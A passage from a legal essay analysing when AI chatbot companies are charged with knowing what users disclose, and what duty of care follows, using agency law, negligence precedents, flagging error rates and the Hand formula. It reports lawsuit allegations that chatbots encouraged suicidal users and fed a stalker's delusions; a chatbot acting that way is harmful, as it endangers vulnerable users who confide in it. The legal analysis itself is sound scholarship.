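After publishing this estimate, OpenAI can hardly argue that it did not foresee suicidal people confiding in ChatGPT. The estimate supports claims about what the product should do for everyone, such as how it should respond to talk of suicide and what warnings it should carry. It is less useful for proving what OpenAI knew before October 2025, including when Adam Raine died six months earlier. Research by others can also give a company general knowledge. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* mentions a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 24% had used language models for mental health.

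None of these figures identifies anyone. But OpenAI needed some method for recognising such conversations to produce its estimate, and a plaintiff could ask why it did not apply that method to the conversation at issue. OpenAI might answer that it had studied only a sample, or that a method good enough to estimate a total can still be wrong about many individuals. Both answers are plausible, but the strength of the second depends on how often the method makes mistakes.

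According to McGuireWoods's summary of the Shamblin complaint, the parents allege that OpenAI had "actual and constructive knowledge" that ChatGPT's human-like design hid its limitations and encouraged people to use it in place of human support. This allegation concerns the product and its users in general. The parents also allege that OpenAI had accumulated data on their son's suicidal thinking. That allegation concerns him alone, and it is much harder to say who at OpenAI knew what the data showed.

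### From a typed message to an outside complaint

When the woman with epilepsy discloses her condition, the information may go no further than the current chat. The model processes her sentence with the rest of the conversation whenever it generates a reply, but no employee sees it, so nobody has actual knowledge in the *Sulyma* sense. A claim that someone should have read it is also weak, because it would be unreasonable to expect staff to read hundreds of millions of people's chats as they happen. She has a better argument that the system had the sentence available and still produced a flashing animation. That argument concerns how the company built the system and does not require anyone to have known about her.

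The program may also store her condition as a memory and use it in later chats. The company then has a lasting record of a fact that its software selected for storage. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a specialised version called safety summaries. A model trained for the task writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's tests on simulated high-risk conversations, safe responses across separate chats improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

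If such a note exists, the company will find it hard to say that the information was lost among millions of messages. The note could still be wrong about an individual, although OpenAI's evaluations gave the summaries a good average score of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so a woman who mentions epilepsy would have to rely on ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which may not have saved the fact.

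An automated flag is more than a stored memory, because it means the software has classified the conversation as possibly dangerous. The Raine and Gavalas families both rely heavily on flags. An unread flag gives no person actual knowledge, but it is a much better basis for constructive knowledge than a stored chat, because the company created it to pick out conversations that may need attention. What reasonable care requires next depends partly on the flag's purpose, such as whether it was meant to feed a monthly statistic or alert a reviewer.

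OpenAI now has a feature of the second kind. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how adults can name a friend or relative for the company to alert. When the software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, trained staff review the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. If a flag for an enrolled user went unread for a week, her lawyers could compare the delay with OpenAI's own target. The target isn't legally binding and has little bearing on users who never enrolled, but it is evidence of what the company thought it could do.

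When a reviewer reads a conversation, the company usually counts as knowing what it says, because the law treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in doing their jobs. The facts must be relevant to the employee's work. A death threat read by a safety reviewer clearly qualifies, but a mention of a user's epilepsy that an engineer notices while fixing a billing error may not. A reviewer who misjudges a conversation, as Doe says OpenAI's reviewer did, has still read it, even if she dismisses the flag as a false alarm. OpenAI would therefore do better to defend the decision as reasonable than to deny knowing the facts behind it. Human review is also part of the dispute over the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

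A complaint from outside the company that reaches an employee may contain facts that no chat log would reveal, such as what the user has been doing offline, but the company cannot assume the complaint is true. A bitter former partner might invent a stalking allegation to get someone's account closed. The company therefore has actual knowledge of the allegation and a good reason to look at the account. If it never looks, a court may treat it as knowing what it would have found.

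Users can also write to the company directly. Doe's stalker allegedly emailed OpenAI's safety staff several times after the company restored his account, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*. If so, his emails may be stronger evidence of what OpenAI knew than similar messages typed to ChatGPT, because he sent them to people whose job was to handle them.

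### Whether a company knows what its software has processed

In the first three of these situations, the information is in the company's computers and no employee has read it. The company's lawyers could argue that it therefore knew nothing:

1. A company has no mind, so it knows a fact only if the law attributes someone's knowledge to it.
2. The law attributes to a company what its agents learn within their work.
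3. Only a legal person can be an agent.
4. A chatbot or a flagging program is not a legal person.
5. Therefore, a company does not know what only its software has processed.

The second premise is settled law. An agent, such as an employee, acts on behalf of another, called the principal, and under the principal's control. Section 5.03 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of this area, treats a principal as knowing facts that an agent "knows or has reason to know" if they are material to the agent's duties. *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) gives the example of an art collector whose agent sells one of her paintings as a Vermeer. The collector doesn't know that it is a forgery, but her agent does, so the law treats her as knowing and the buyer can sue her for fraud.

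California courts similarly charge a principal with an agent's knowledge, and with notice given to the agent, if the agent was acting within the scope of his authority, according to Ahead of Schedule Law's *What Is Imputed Agent Knowledge Under California's Real Estate Disclosure Rules* (2017). But a professional who only advises the principal, without representing it to outsiders, is not an agent for this purpose. AI companies could try to use this limit for the outside clinicians they hire to assess conversations, but it would not help with employees on a safety team. The exception described by Loewenstein (2013), in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, would not help with them either. It covers knowledge an agent acquires through conduct entirely adverse to the principal, and an employee who reviews conversations hastily and badly is still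 working for the company.

The premises about software are also well supported. DeMott, the Restatement's Reporter (lead drafter), wrote in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a computer program cannot be an agent because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. The common law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

The argument gives no reason to think that a company can come to know something only through its agents. Section 5.03 explains when an agent's knowledge counts, but it does not follow that nothing else does. To test the argument with DeMott's fax machine, suppose a customer faxes a travel company to say that she has epilepsy, and the page lies in the tray for a month. The machine is not an agent and has no knowledge to impute to the company, but any court would still ask whether someone should have collected the fax. At most, then,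 the argument shows that the company lacked actual knowledge. The company could still have constructive knowledge, which does not depend on whether anyone read the fax.

Plaintiffs can also reply that the company designed the software to receive and use this information. Unlike a fax machine, ChatGPT adapts its answers to what users tell it, and OpenAI says it trains the model to use earlier signs of distress when responding to later messages. It would be odd for a company to advertise that its product takes account of what users say and then argue that their disclosures are like unopened post.

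This reply is more persuasive about design than about knowledge. A manufacturer can design a car to detect that its driver has not fastened the seat belt. We would say that the car should sound a warning, but we would not say that the manufacturer knows about this driver. Similarly, ChatGPT's ability to use a disclosure is a reason to expect it to respond sensibly, whether or not anyone at OpenAI ever becomes aware of the user. The comparison is imperfect because the manufacturer may never receive the sensor's data, while OpenAI keeps many of its users' conversations on computers it controls.

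That difference supports another reply, which is that a company can be expected to consult the records it holds. This reply is much stronger for records the company has already sorted than for its records as a whole. OpenAI holds so many private conversations that reasonable care cannot require it to read them all, and many users would be appalled if it tried. But if its software has put a conversation at the top of a list of possible emergencies, the company can manage to read that one. The same goes for an account named in a complaint, because the complaint gives the company a specific reason to open it.

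DeMott's explanation of the rule about agents also favours the plaintiffs. She argues that agents are often reluctant to pass on facts their principals would rather not know, and that the rule addresses this by treating the principal as knowing those facts anyway. Although software has no such reluctance, the employees who decide which flags reach a reviewer and which stay in a database may well sense what their employer would prefer not to hear. If only the flags that reached a reviewer counted as the company's knowledge, those employees could decide what the company knew.

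Mukherjee and Chang (2026) make a more ambitious proposal in *Operational Agency*. They want courts to treat an AI system's predictive processing as evidence of foresight, and then to trace responsibility back to the people who built or deployed it. They accept that AI systems are not legal persons, but worry that companies can use a system's independence to avoid liability, since someone who gives it only general instructions may not know specifically what it goes on to do. On this approach, a high self-harm score would be evidence that the danger was foreseeable even if nobody read the score. That seems right, because the company had tools that could detect the danger. But the score does not show that anyone foresaw the danger, so it adds little to claims that require actual knowledge.

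A court can probably decide most negligence cases without settling whether a company knows what only its software has processed. It can ask instead whether a reasonable company would have arranged for the software to act on the information or for a person to see it. The defense that no person knew is stronger against claims for punitive damages, so plaintiffs seeking them will look for evidence that someone did, such as a reviewer who saw the information or an email that mentions it.

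Even when humans read the material, different people may know different parts of it. If different employees handled the account review and the notice in Doe's case, agency law would still treat OpenAI as knowing the facts each of them learned. It is less clear whether the law would also treat OpenAI as knowing what someone would have concluded from both together.

### False alarms

How much a company learns from flagging a conversation depends on how often its flags are wrong. OpenAI has said that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations, and that because these conversations are so rare, even an accurate system may flag more people who are safe than people who are not.

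An illustrative calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 0.15% of one million weekly users, or 1,500 people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning, which is the rate OpenAI estimates. Suppose also that the software flags 90% of these people and wrongly flags either 1% or 0.1% of everyone else. Apart from OpenAI's rate, these figures are invented.

| Illustrative result for one million users | 1% of other users flagged | 0.1% of other users flagged |
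|---|---|---|
| People correctly flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| People wrongly flagged | 9,985 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flagged people who show the signs | 12% | 57% |

About seven out of eight people the less accurate software flags are false alarms, even though it wrongly flags only 1% of the users who show no signs. Across 800 million users, it would flag about nine million people a week. If each review took five minutes, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers.

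If a flagged user has a 12% chance of being suicidal, an unread flag would not support a finding of wilful blindness, because the company has no reason to believe it highly probable that this user is suicidal. The flag is still useful evidence, since it raises the estimated chance from 0.15% to 12%, or about 80 times. We would expect a doctor who learned that a patient had a 12% chance of planning suicide to do something about it.

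The company's response to a flag should depend on how much harm a mistake would cause. If ChatGPT responds by answering more carefully and mentioning a crisis line, a false alarm briefly irritates the user. If the company tells her brother that she may be suicidal, a false alarm exposes a private conversation and perhaps damages a relationship. The Trusted Contact feature reflects this difference. ChatGPT automatically encourages the user to reach out to the person she has named, but OpenAI notifies that person only after a human review. The same flag can therefore be reliable enough for one precaution and too unreliable for another, so it is unhelpful to ask whether flags in general give a company knowledge.

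Repeated flags are harder to interpret because the software's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If they were, a second flag on the same user would raise the chance from 12% to about 92%, and a third would put it beyond serious doubt. But a novelist writing about a suicidal character may set off the software every evening for a month, always for the same reason. Google similarly describes Jonathan Gavalas's conversations as role-play. The number of flags in his case and in Adam Raine's is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless the families can show that the flagged messages raised concern in different ways. Adam's parents could point to his photographs of injuries and the date he named, which are hard to explain as one recurring error.

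The Raines allege that 23 of Adam's messages scored above 90% for self-harm. These scores can be read as probabilities only if the software is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten messages with such a score really do involve self-harm. OpenAI can test this by having people check a sample. If it did so and the scores were reliable, it will struggle to explain why nobody acted on them. If it never checked, it has little basis for telling a jury that the scores were too unreliable to act on.

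## How knowing of a weakness raises the care that is owed

A plaintiff who proves that OpenAI or Google knew of a user's illness must still show that this knowledge obliged the company to act differently. Negligence law deals with this largely through foreseeability, which matters at two points. The judge asks whether this kind of conduct foreseeably leads to this kind of harm, which helps determine whether the company owes a duty of care. If it does, the jury asks how likely and how serious the harm would have seemed to a reasonable company with the same knowledge, which helps set the standard of care.

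A driver owes pedestrians a duty of care whether or not he could have foreseen the particular man he hit. But if he saw that the man was carrying a white cane, that matters a good deal in judging whether he drove carefully enough. Likewise, what the woman with epilepsy typed affects how careful the company had to be with her, not whether it owed her a duty at all.

Companies have a reason to blur the questions of duty and breach. A judge can rule on duty before discovery, so a company that persuades the judge it could not have foreseen harm to this user may win before it has to hand over its records. If the same argument is relevant only to breach, a jury will usually hear it, along with evidence from the flags and chat logs.

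### California's factors and Florida's zone of risk

California starts from the rule that everyone must take reasonable care, and its judges use a list of factors to decide when to make an exception. The list comes from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest injured his hand on a broken bathroom tap that his host knew about and had not mentioned. The California Supreme Court's *Vasilenko v. Grace Family Church* repeats the factors:

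- how foreseeable harm to the plaintiff was
- how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered injury
- how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury
- how much moral blame attaches to the conduct
- the policy of preventing future harm
- the burden on the defendant, and the consequences for the community, of imposing a duty
- the availability, cost and prevalence of insurance for the risk

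According to the same decision, courts should make an exception only where public policy clearly supports one. A user who says that a chatbot injured her therefore begins with a duty in her favor, and the company has to argue it away. (If she says only that the company failed to protect her, she needs a special relationship first.)

It is unclear how a user's disclosure affects these factors, because California judges apply them to categories of conduct and the result depends on how they define the category. If the category is "running a general-purpose chatbot", one user's disclosure makes no difference to duty, and foreseeability has to rest on figures such as OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. If the category is "continuing as before after a user has disclosed a danger", several factors weigh more heavily against the company, because the harm is easier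 to foresee, the blame is greater, and the burden is smaller when the company does not have to search for the people at risk.

The factor that most helps the company is probably the consequences for the community. The company could argue that a duty would lead chatbots to refuse to discuss suicide or medication with anybody. That worry is serious, but it concerns what reasonable care requires, and a jury can consider it when deciding whether the company was careless.

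Sugarman, in *Justice Roger J. Traynor, Pragmatism, and the Current California Supreme Court*, makes a similar complaint about the factors in general. He calls the court's reliance on them misguided because they encourage judges to find that the defendant owed no duty when it simply was not careless. Judges could easily make this mistake in chatbot suits. Suppose a man mentions once that he has been feeling low, and ChatGPT goes on helping him with a spreadsheet. Most people would say that OpenAI was not careless. A ruling that OpenAI owes no duty of care to users who mention their moods would go much further, because it would also defeat the claim of a user who had mentioned suicide forty times.

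Florida uses a different test for duty. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), the state's supreme court held that a duty arises "whenever a human endeavor creates a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant's conduct must have created a "zone of risk", and the defendant must have been in a position to control that risk. Because the risk can be "generalized", a defendant can owe a duty to someone it knows nothing about.

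### What the judge relied on in Garcia

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied this test in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which Megan Garcia brought after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and therefore owed him no duty. Under Florida law, a defendant is not ordinarily liable for another person's suicide, although it can assume a duty by taking custody and control of someone, as a hospital does with a patient. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of Sewell. She relied instead on Character.AI's control over its own app, which she says targeted minors, and the judge noted that she cited no authority for this argument.

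Judge Conway still held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty, though her reasoning takes up only a few sentences. The complaint was "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew of the app's inherent risks, and by releasing it to the public they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. On the facts alleged, they therefore had a duty either to lessen the risk or to make sure people were sufficiently protected from it.

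The defendants' alleged knowledge was general. Among other allegations, the judge cited one that Google's employees had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to text from a language model. Sewell's therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, but the judge did not ask whether Character.AI knew about that, and she did not rely on anything he had told a chatbot. She took the same approach to Garcia's claim that Google aided and abetted Character.AI, although that claim requires more knowledge. In Florida, the defendant must actually know of the wrongdoing, so a bank that merely disregards red flags on a customer's account is not liable. The judge thought that Google's internal reports on the dangers of LaMDA, the model on which Garcia says Character.AI was built, could show such knowledge, though the reports concerned a product and not a particular user.

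The ruling is therefore most useful to families like the Habibs, who do not allege that their son disclosed any illness. It offers little guidance on what a disclosure adds to the duty of care. Almost every product creates some foreseeable risk, yet the judge did not explain why the special rule about suicide, which she had just set out, did not limit the general rule. An appeals court might have addressed this, but the case settled first.

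Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, read the decision broadly. Its *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) described harms that all four defendants "had a legal duty to prevent", but the court ruled only that she had alleged a duty to take precautions. Matthew Bergman, another of her lawyers, was more careful, saying in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) that the court "did not pick winners or losers". Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* raised the possibility that early victories like this one give plaintiffs false hope.

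Companies can also argue that harm was unforeseeable because nobody can predict what a chatbot will write. Mukherjee and Chang cite several legal scholars who think AI's unpredictability strains the foreseeability standard. It is probably less of a problem here than they fear, because a defendant has to foresee only the kind of harm. A company that knows its model sometimes encourages suicidal users to harm themselves can foresee that someone will get hurt, even if it could not have predicted the model's exact words.

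### A minority the defendant should expect

General knowledge can also raise the standard of care. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), a House of Lords case, the claimant was a blind man who walked alone to work each morning along a London pavement. The Board's workers were digging a trench there and, instead of a barrier, had laid a punner, a heavy tool with a long handle, across the pavement, sloping from a few inches above the ground to about two feet. This was enough to warn a sighted person, but Haley's white cane missed it, and he fell and lost his hearing.

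According to Casemine's *Haley v. London Electricity Board*, the Board argued that it owed care only to able-bodied pedestrians unless it had specific notice of others, and that a wider duty would force it to guard against every conceivable infirmity. The Lords unanimously disagreed. Everyday experience and statistics showed that blind people used city pavements, so the Board should have expected them. A light fence about two feet high would have protected Haley, who was blind, and the Post Office already used such fences. The Lords distinguished blindness from rare susceptibilities that nobody would anticipate.

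The Board owed Haley a duty of care whether or not its workers knew he existed. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not design its product only for robust users, because a minority can be small and still foreseeable. OpenAI has counted the vulnerable minority among its own users. The woman with epilepsy could rely on *Haley* even if she had never mentioned her condition, because a limit on flashing, like the fence, is cheap, protects people the company should expect, and would hardly be noticed by anyone else.

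Other precautions are much less like the fence. If ChatGPT refused to discuss suicide with anybody, it would turn away nurses, novelists and bereaved parents, whereas Haley's fence would have kept out nobody who needed to be in the trench. The Lords also knew that the fence would work, because a blind person's cane can detect it, but it is less clear what words help a suicidal person. *Haley* supports safeguards for everyone that impose little burden, but it is a poor argument for a precaution that would be intolerable if a company applied it to every user.

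### An individual the defendant knows about

Knowing which person is vulnerable helps with this difficulty, because the defendant can limit the precaution to that person. Edward Paris, a garage hand for a London council, was practically blind in his left eye from a wartime injury. The council did not know this when it hired him in 1942, but in 1946 its medical officer examined him and reported that his disability made him unfit to join the pension scheme. The council had still not given him goggles in May 1947, when he hit a bolt with a steel hammer and a piece of metal flew into his right eye and blinded it.

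In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), a majority of the House of Lords held that an employer must take account of a weakness it knows about or ought to know about in an employee. Paris was a mechanic with one bad eye. The council's cleansing officer testified that in 37 years he had never seen a mechanic wear goggles for the kind of repair Paris was doing. The Court of Appeal had held that the bad eye was irrelevant because it did not make Paris more likely than his colleagues to have an accident. The majority restored the finding of negligence because an accident to his good eye would leave him blind. Lord Simonds dissented because he doubted that the risk was serious enough to require goggles, but he too saw "no valid reason" for ignoring how badly this employee would suffer.

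The Lords accepted that the council might have done nothing wrong if a man with two good eyes had been swinging the hammer. The same omission was careless towards Paris because the council knew he had only one good eye. His case also shows that knowing of a weakness can raise the standard of care even when the weakness doesn't make an accident more likely. A user who tells a chatbot that he takes blood thinners and then asks about woodworking is in a similar position, since he is no more likely than anyone else to cut himself, but a cut could be much worse for him. The woman with epilepsy differs from Paris because her condition makes injury more likely.

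OpenAI must take account of what a user tells it about her vulnerability, though it can reasonably do less for her than the council could do for Paris. The council learned of Paris's disability through a medical examination, so it had no reason to doubt the disability, and as his employer it could order him to wear goggles. OpenAI has only the user's word, and she can ignore a warning or open a new chat.

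Mental illness is a harder case because it is less visible than a missing eye and people differ in how much they can bear. The leading English guidance comes from *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), in which the Court of Appeal decided four appeals about employees who had broken down under stress at work. The Society of Radiographers' *Resource Handout for Hub Health and Safety Managing stress in the workplace* reproduces parts of the judgment. An employer may normally expect an employee to cope with the ordinary strains of the work, unless it knows of "some particular problem or vulnerability". The court thought mental illness was generally less foreseeable than physical injury, but that an employer may find it easier to foresee in someone it knows than in people in general.

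In *Bonser v UK Coal Mining Ltd* (2003), Lord Phillips explained that most employees are robust enough to cope with a heavy workload. A claimant must therefore normally show that the employer had particular reason to fear that this employee would break down. The employer in that case had no such reason and was not liable.

*Hatton* lets an employer assume that a worker can withstand the normal pressures of a job, such as a long day or a difficult manager, until the worker reveals a weakness. Chatbot companies can use it to argue against plaintiffs like the Habibs that they may assume ordinary resilience in a user who has revealed no weakness. The same argument hurts them in the Raine and Shamblin cases, where the users allegedly revealed a great deal. The assumption also covers only normal pressures, and the conversations about death that the Habibs' lawyers describe are not a normal pressure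 of getting help from software. A company cannot presume that a healthy 15-year-old will withstand such conversations merely because he can withstand ordinary use.

Personnel Today's *Hartman v South Essex Mental Health and Community Care NHS Trust* reports that the Court of Appeal later said nobody should read the guidance as though it were a statute. The court also held in one of the appeals that it was wrong to treat the employer as knowing what an employee had disclosed in confidence about her health. AI companies could compare private chats to such confidences, but the comparison is weak where the complaint concerns the chatbot's own reply. Occupational health staff keep medical details from managers for the employee's sake, and it seems fair not to blame managers for what they never saw. But the user confided in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT then gave the answer that she says injured her. Similarly,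 an occupational health nurse who gave an employee dangerous advice could not use the duty of confidentiality as a defence.

*Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2002) is the closest of the older cases to the epilepsy example. Heidi Happel was allergic to aspirin, ibuprofen and acetaminophen. Workers at a Wal-Mart pharmacy in Illinois had asked about her allergies every time she visited, about six times in all, and her answers were in the pharmacy's computer. In August 1993, her doctor prescribed Toradol, a painkiller that people with an aspirin allergy should not take. The doctor knew about her allergies but did not know that they ruled out this drug.

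The pharmacy's manager testified that the pharmacist would have had to override the computer system to fill the prescription. When Happel's husband came to collect the drug, a worker asked him about her allergies, and he listed them again. The bottle he was given carried no warning about them. Within 40 minutes of taking the first dose, Happel was struggling to breathe, and emergency room doctors found that she was in anaphylactic shock.

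The Illinois Supreme Court weighed four factors to decide whether Wal-Mart owed a duty to a customer with drug allergies: the foreseeability of injury, its likelihood, the burden of preventing it, and the consequences of placing that burden on the defendant. Wal-Mart knew about the allergies and knew that the drug was unsafe for people who had them. To prevent the injury, it only had to telephone the doctor or warn the patient. One pharmacist testified that she already contacted doctors about allergies once or twice a month. The court added that customers who answer a pharmacy's questions about their allergies rely on it to use the answers, since it has no other reason to ask. Wal-Mart objected that pharmacies would stop asking, but the court thought that the reasons for a duty far outweighed this risk. It recognised a "narrow duty" to warn and left the question of whether Wal-Mart had breached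 it for trial.

Illinois courts have kept the duty narrow. National Law Review's *Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn* describes a later appeal in which the judges distinguished *Happel* because Wal-Mart had actual knowledge of the allergy, the conflict with the drug, and the danger of injury or death. HarrisMartin's *Pharmacies Not Liable for Failure to Warn Patient of Excessive Quantities* (2016) reports on another case, in which a man's methadone prescriptions were allegedly excessive. The court held that state law did not require two pharmacies with access to his prescription history to monitor it for unusually large or frequent prescriptions. The *Happel* court explained why doses are treated differently. A dose that is excessive for one patient may be right for another, so spotting the problem takes medical judgment, whereas a pharmacist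 who sees a known allergy only has to mention it.

The epilepsy animation falls on Happel's side of this line, because the woman has stated her condition, flashing images are a well-known danger to people with it, and a one-sentence warning would be enough. Adam Raine's conversations are more like the methadone history, because the danger built up over months and someone had to interpret it. His parents can answer that they are not asking OpenAI to start monitoring, because its software was already monitoring him.

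Even the epilepsy case differs from Happel's. Wal-Mart asked its customers about allergies so that it could protect them, while ChatGPT's users volunteer their medical histories in the middle of other requests and may not expect anyone to keep track. The pharmacist who filled Happel's prescription had her record available, and Wal-Mart did not dispute that it knew about her allergies, but an AI company would dispute that it knew about a user's epilepsy. The plaintiff does have one advantage over Happel, because the Illinois courts were reluctant to make pharmacists interfere between doctor and patient, and someone who takes her medical questions to a chatbot may have no doctor involved.

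### The eggshell-skull rule

These cases differ from the eggshell-skull rule, under which a careless defendant pays for the whole injury even if an unusual weakness made it far worse than anyone could have foreseen. The name comes from the example of a person with a skull as thin as an eggshell, who dies from a knock that would have bruised someone else. The rule determines how much harm the defendant pays for once fault is established. It cannot be used to establish fault, and it applies whether or not the defendant knew of the weakness.

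If the council had neither known nor had reason to know about Paris's left eye, leaving him without goggles would probably not have been careless, and he would have recovered nothing under the eggshell-skull rule. If the work had been so dangerous that every mechanic needed goggles, the council would have been careless towards all of them by not providing any. It would then have had to pay Paris for total blindness, even if it had thought he had two good eyes.

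A user who never mentioned her depression can rely on the rule if the chatbot's reply would have been careless towards anyone. The company could not escape liability by arguing that a sturdier person would not have been harmed by the reply. It may still pay less than the full cost of her illness. CMS's *Important case for Employers involved in Workplace Stress Related Claims* notes that under *Hatton*, damages take account of any existing disorder and of the chance that the claimant would have fallen ill anyway.

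### Weighing the burden against the risk

The older cases all compare the trouble of a precaution with the danger of doing without it. Judge Learned Hand put the comparison into algebra in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while nobody was aboard to look after it. On his formula, it is negligent to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss if the harm occurs.

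Suppose a precaution, such as having a trained person read a conversation and adjust the system's response, costs $50 and would prevent a death or severe injury valued at $10 million. These numbers and all those that follow are illustrative.

| What the company knows | P | P × L | B | Negligent to omit the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this user | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $50 | No |
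| The user has disclosed a danger | 1 in 2,000 | $5,000 | $50 | Yes |

The precaution and the possible injury are the same in both rows. Only the probability changes, because the company has learned something about the user. The company becomes negligent once P passes one in 200,000, where P × L equals $50. The disclosure in the table multiplies the probability by 500, but a much less informative one would be enough if it multiplied the probability by more than five.

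The formula also explains why *Haley* and *Paris* called for different kinds of precaution. If 0.15% of users face a risk of one in 2,000, the rest face none, and the company cannot tell them apart, the average risk is about one in 1.3 million, and protecting an average user is worth $7.50. A $50 review of every user would be excessive, but a safeguard for all users, like the fence in *Haley*, would be well worth having at a dollar per user. Once the company can identify the users at risk, the $50 review is worthwhile for them. In *Paris*, the council's knowledge increased L and left P unchanged.

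Nobody can measure the chance that a particular conversation will end in a death, and many people object to putting a price on a death. Hand's original formula also assumes that the precaution always works. If a review prevented only one in ten of the injuries, it would still be worth $500 after a disclosure, ten times its cost. A jury doesn't need exact figures to see that a cheap precaution against a grave and fairly likely injury was worth taking. The dispute will usually be about P, the probability of injury, which should reflect what the company knew or should have known, and about what belongs in B, the burden of the precaution.

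### Doubtful disclosures and harmful precautions

Companies can object that a disclosure may be false or ambiguous. People test chatbots, exaggerate, write fiction and ask questions on behalf of friends. "I can't do this any more" could refer to suicide or to a tax return. Employers, by contrast, know their employees, and according to Personnel Today, *Hatton* generally allows them to take what employees say at face value.

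If chatbot companies were allowed to take users at their word, this would help users who disclose a condition plainly, but also the company when a user in danger insists that he is fine or that he is only writing a story. It would be odd to apply this rule to a user who has already described several suicide attempts, because a careful listener would weigh his reassurance against everything else he had said.

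Doubt about a disclosure lowers P, but not necessarily to zero. Suppose that only 12% of users who seem to disclose a danger really face one, as with the less accurate flagging software described earlier, and that the rest face no risk. The value of protecting each user falls from $5,000 to $600, which still easily justifies a $50 precaution. Some precautions cost so little that the truth of the disclosure hardly matters. For example, the company loses nothing by giving the woman a slower animation, even if she is lying about her epilepsy.

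The other objection is more troubling, because intervening can itself do harm. Someone who confides in a chatbot and then finds the police at his door may never confide in anyone again. A man who once mentioned that he has bipolar disorder may find that the system treats his enthusiasm about a new job as a symptom. The formula can account for these harms if B includes them. If contacting a relative has a one in ten chance of causing $10,000 worth of harm, that adds $1,000 to the $50 cost and brings B to $1,050. The company should then make contact after a clear disclosure, when protection is worth $5,000, but not after a doubtful one, when it is worth $600.

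English courts have faced the same problem with employers who could protect an employee only by dismissing him. In the last of the four *Hatton* appeals, the Court of Appeal found that a man could not cope with changes at work, although the demands on him were not excessive. His employers did not know that his doctor had advised him to change jobs. The court held that even if they had realised that something should be done, they could not reasonably have been expected to do anything, because dismissal was the only solution. In *Withers v Perry Chain Co Ltd* (1961), an employee with dermatitis went back to work when both the employer and the employee knew there was a small risk that the condition would return, and the employer won on appeal.

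A chatbot company seldom faces so limited a choice, since it can usually do something between ignoring a disclosure and closing the account, such as warning the user, asking a question or changing the answer. *Withers* is still a useful reminder that an adult who understands a risk may choose to take it. If ChatGPT warns the woman that the animation could trigger a seizure and offers her one that doesn't flash, but she asks for the original because a colleague will present it while she is out of the room, the company has a good case that it took reasonable care.

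## When a company must act to prevent suicide or violence

Stepney council set Edward Paris to work without goggles, and Wal-Mart sold Heidi Happel the drug that made her ill. In each case, the defendant's own conduct exposed someone to danger. But a chatbot company may learn that a user means to kill himself or someone else and do nothing. Survivors of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, say that OpenAI did this.

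By default, the law imposes no duty to rescue. The opinion in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* gives two main reasons. People should be free to decide whether to help a stranger, and it is hard to say who should be liable when fifty people could have helped and none did. Neither reason applies very well to a chatbot company. A business has a weaker claim than a private person to be left alone, and OpenAI may be the only one that can see what a user typed, which would make it easier to say who should be liable.

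But courts do not drop the rule just because the reasons for it are weak. A plaintiff must show that an exception applies, and the defendant's knowledge of the danger is not an exception. The two main exceptions are a special relationship and a voluntary undertaking, where someone who has chosen to help must do so with reasonable care.

### Special relationships

A defendant can have a special relationship with the person in danger if the relationship gives her a right to expect protection, as a hotel guest may expect it from the innkeeper. The defendant can also have a special relationship with the person who poses the danger, if the defendant can control him.

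The best-known case about a dangerous person is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969, a psychiatric patient, Prosenjit Poddar, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff (Lior, 2026, *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*). The therapist notified the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court held that when therapists determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, they must take reasonable care to protect that person.

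The words "should determine" mean that constructive knowledge is enough. The duty came from the therapist's relationship with his patient, and his knowledge affected only when he had to act. A neighbour who heard Poddar say the same thing would have owed Tarasoff no duty, because he had no such relationship with Poddar.

Most states have adopted some version of the rule. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to, and four that do neither. Therapists in California can now satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the threatened person and the police.

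Many people use chatbots as therapists, so *Tarasoff* could arguably apply to the companies that run them. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), wondered whether a therapist's duty to warn would be appropriate when someone substitutes a chatbot for a therapist.

In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), a young man killed himself after receiving counselling from pastors who were not therapists. After an earlier attempt, he had told two of them that he was sorry it had failed. His parents sued, but the Supreme Court of California held that the pastors had no duty to prevent his suicide because they did not have custody or control of him.

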